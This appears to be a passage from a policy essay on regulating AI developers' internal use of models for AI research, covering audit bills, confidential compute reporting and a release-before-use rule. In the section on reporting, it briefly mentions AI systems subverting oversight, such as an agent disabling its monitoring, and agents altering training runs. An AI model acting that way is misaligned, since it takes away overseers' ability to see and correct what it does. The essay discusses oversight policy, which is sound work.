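Congress has considered using outside auditors to check what companies do internally. A draft bill from June 2026 would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The related FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have independent organisations review developers' work. As introduced, it would also have moved the state frontier laws to the federal level, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

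By December, Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was working on a version with disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws. This version would be the most direct attempt so far to regulate the use that worries AI Futures, but Trahan's Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes.

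An auditor with full access could find an internal model that no outsider had heard of, whereas quarterly summaries might leave it out. But Anthropic finished three unreleased models within about four months in 2026, so its staff could adopt and replace a model in the six months between audits. Auditors under the June draft would also check whether a company followed its own safety plan, which is useful only if the plan is good. Auditors would do better to start when a company first gives a new model access to its training systems.

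As one penalty for failing an audit, Kwon and Casper discuss blocking a company's releases until it shows that its internal use complies. This would cost the company a lot of money, but it would also widen the gap unless regulators stopped the internal use at the same time.

### Reports on compute and the risk of helping rivals

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments collect confidential figures on how developers distribute their compute and how much of their research spending goes to capital rather than labour. It also calls for reports of incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. Officials who saw a sudden rise in the compute used by internal agents would know what to investigate, even if the company hadn't announced a new model.

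Compute is a poor measure of danger on its own. A few agents with permission to change a training run could do more damage than thousands that write routine tests. Officials would need to know what the agents are allowed to do as well as how many chips they use.

Developers object that disclosure can help their rivals go faster, and METR accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. The objection is strongest for the methods behind a speed-up, which Anthropic wanted to protect when it redacted METR's assessment. A report that an agent disabled its monitoring gives rivals much less to copy. Compute figures fall in between, since they can hint at a company's research strategy.

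Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could combine the figures for the whole industry. But with only four companies, each could subtract its own figures to learn the total for the other three. Officials who saw only the combined figures also couldn't tell which company's figures had changed. Confidential reports from each company would be more useful to officials, provided they could keep the reports secure.

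### Release before use in AI research

AI Futures proposes in a footnote that companies release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research, at least when the model can do all or nearly all of that research. The public would then learn what the model could do before companies used it to build its successor.

The developer would lose research time under such a rule. If a model makes research 50% faster and needs two months of testing before release, the developer loses the equivalent of one month's work for every new model. It would also lose its head start over rivals. Few companies would accept this voluntarily, so the law would probably have to require it of every leading developer. Even then, rivals' access could speed up AI research across the industry.

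The rule could also make developers release models with faults that only internal use would reveal, of the kind OpenAI found in its model for long-running tasks. The essay proposes trying models first in lower-stakes settings than AI research. For example, a company could let staff use a model for accounting or customer support while keeping it away from the code that trains its successor. Regulators would then have to decide whether fixing a bug in that code counts as research, and they would need access to the company's systems to know it had happened.
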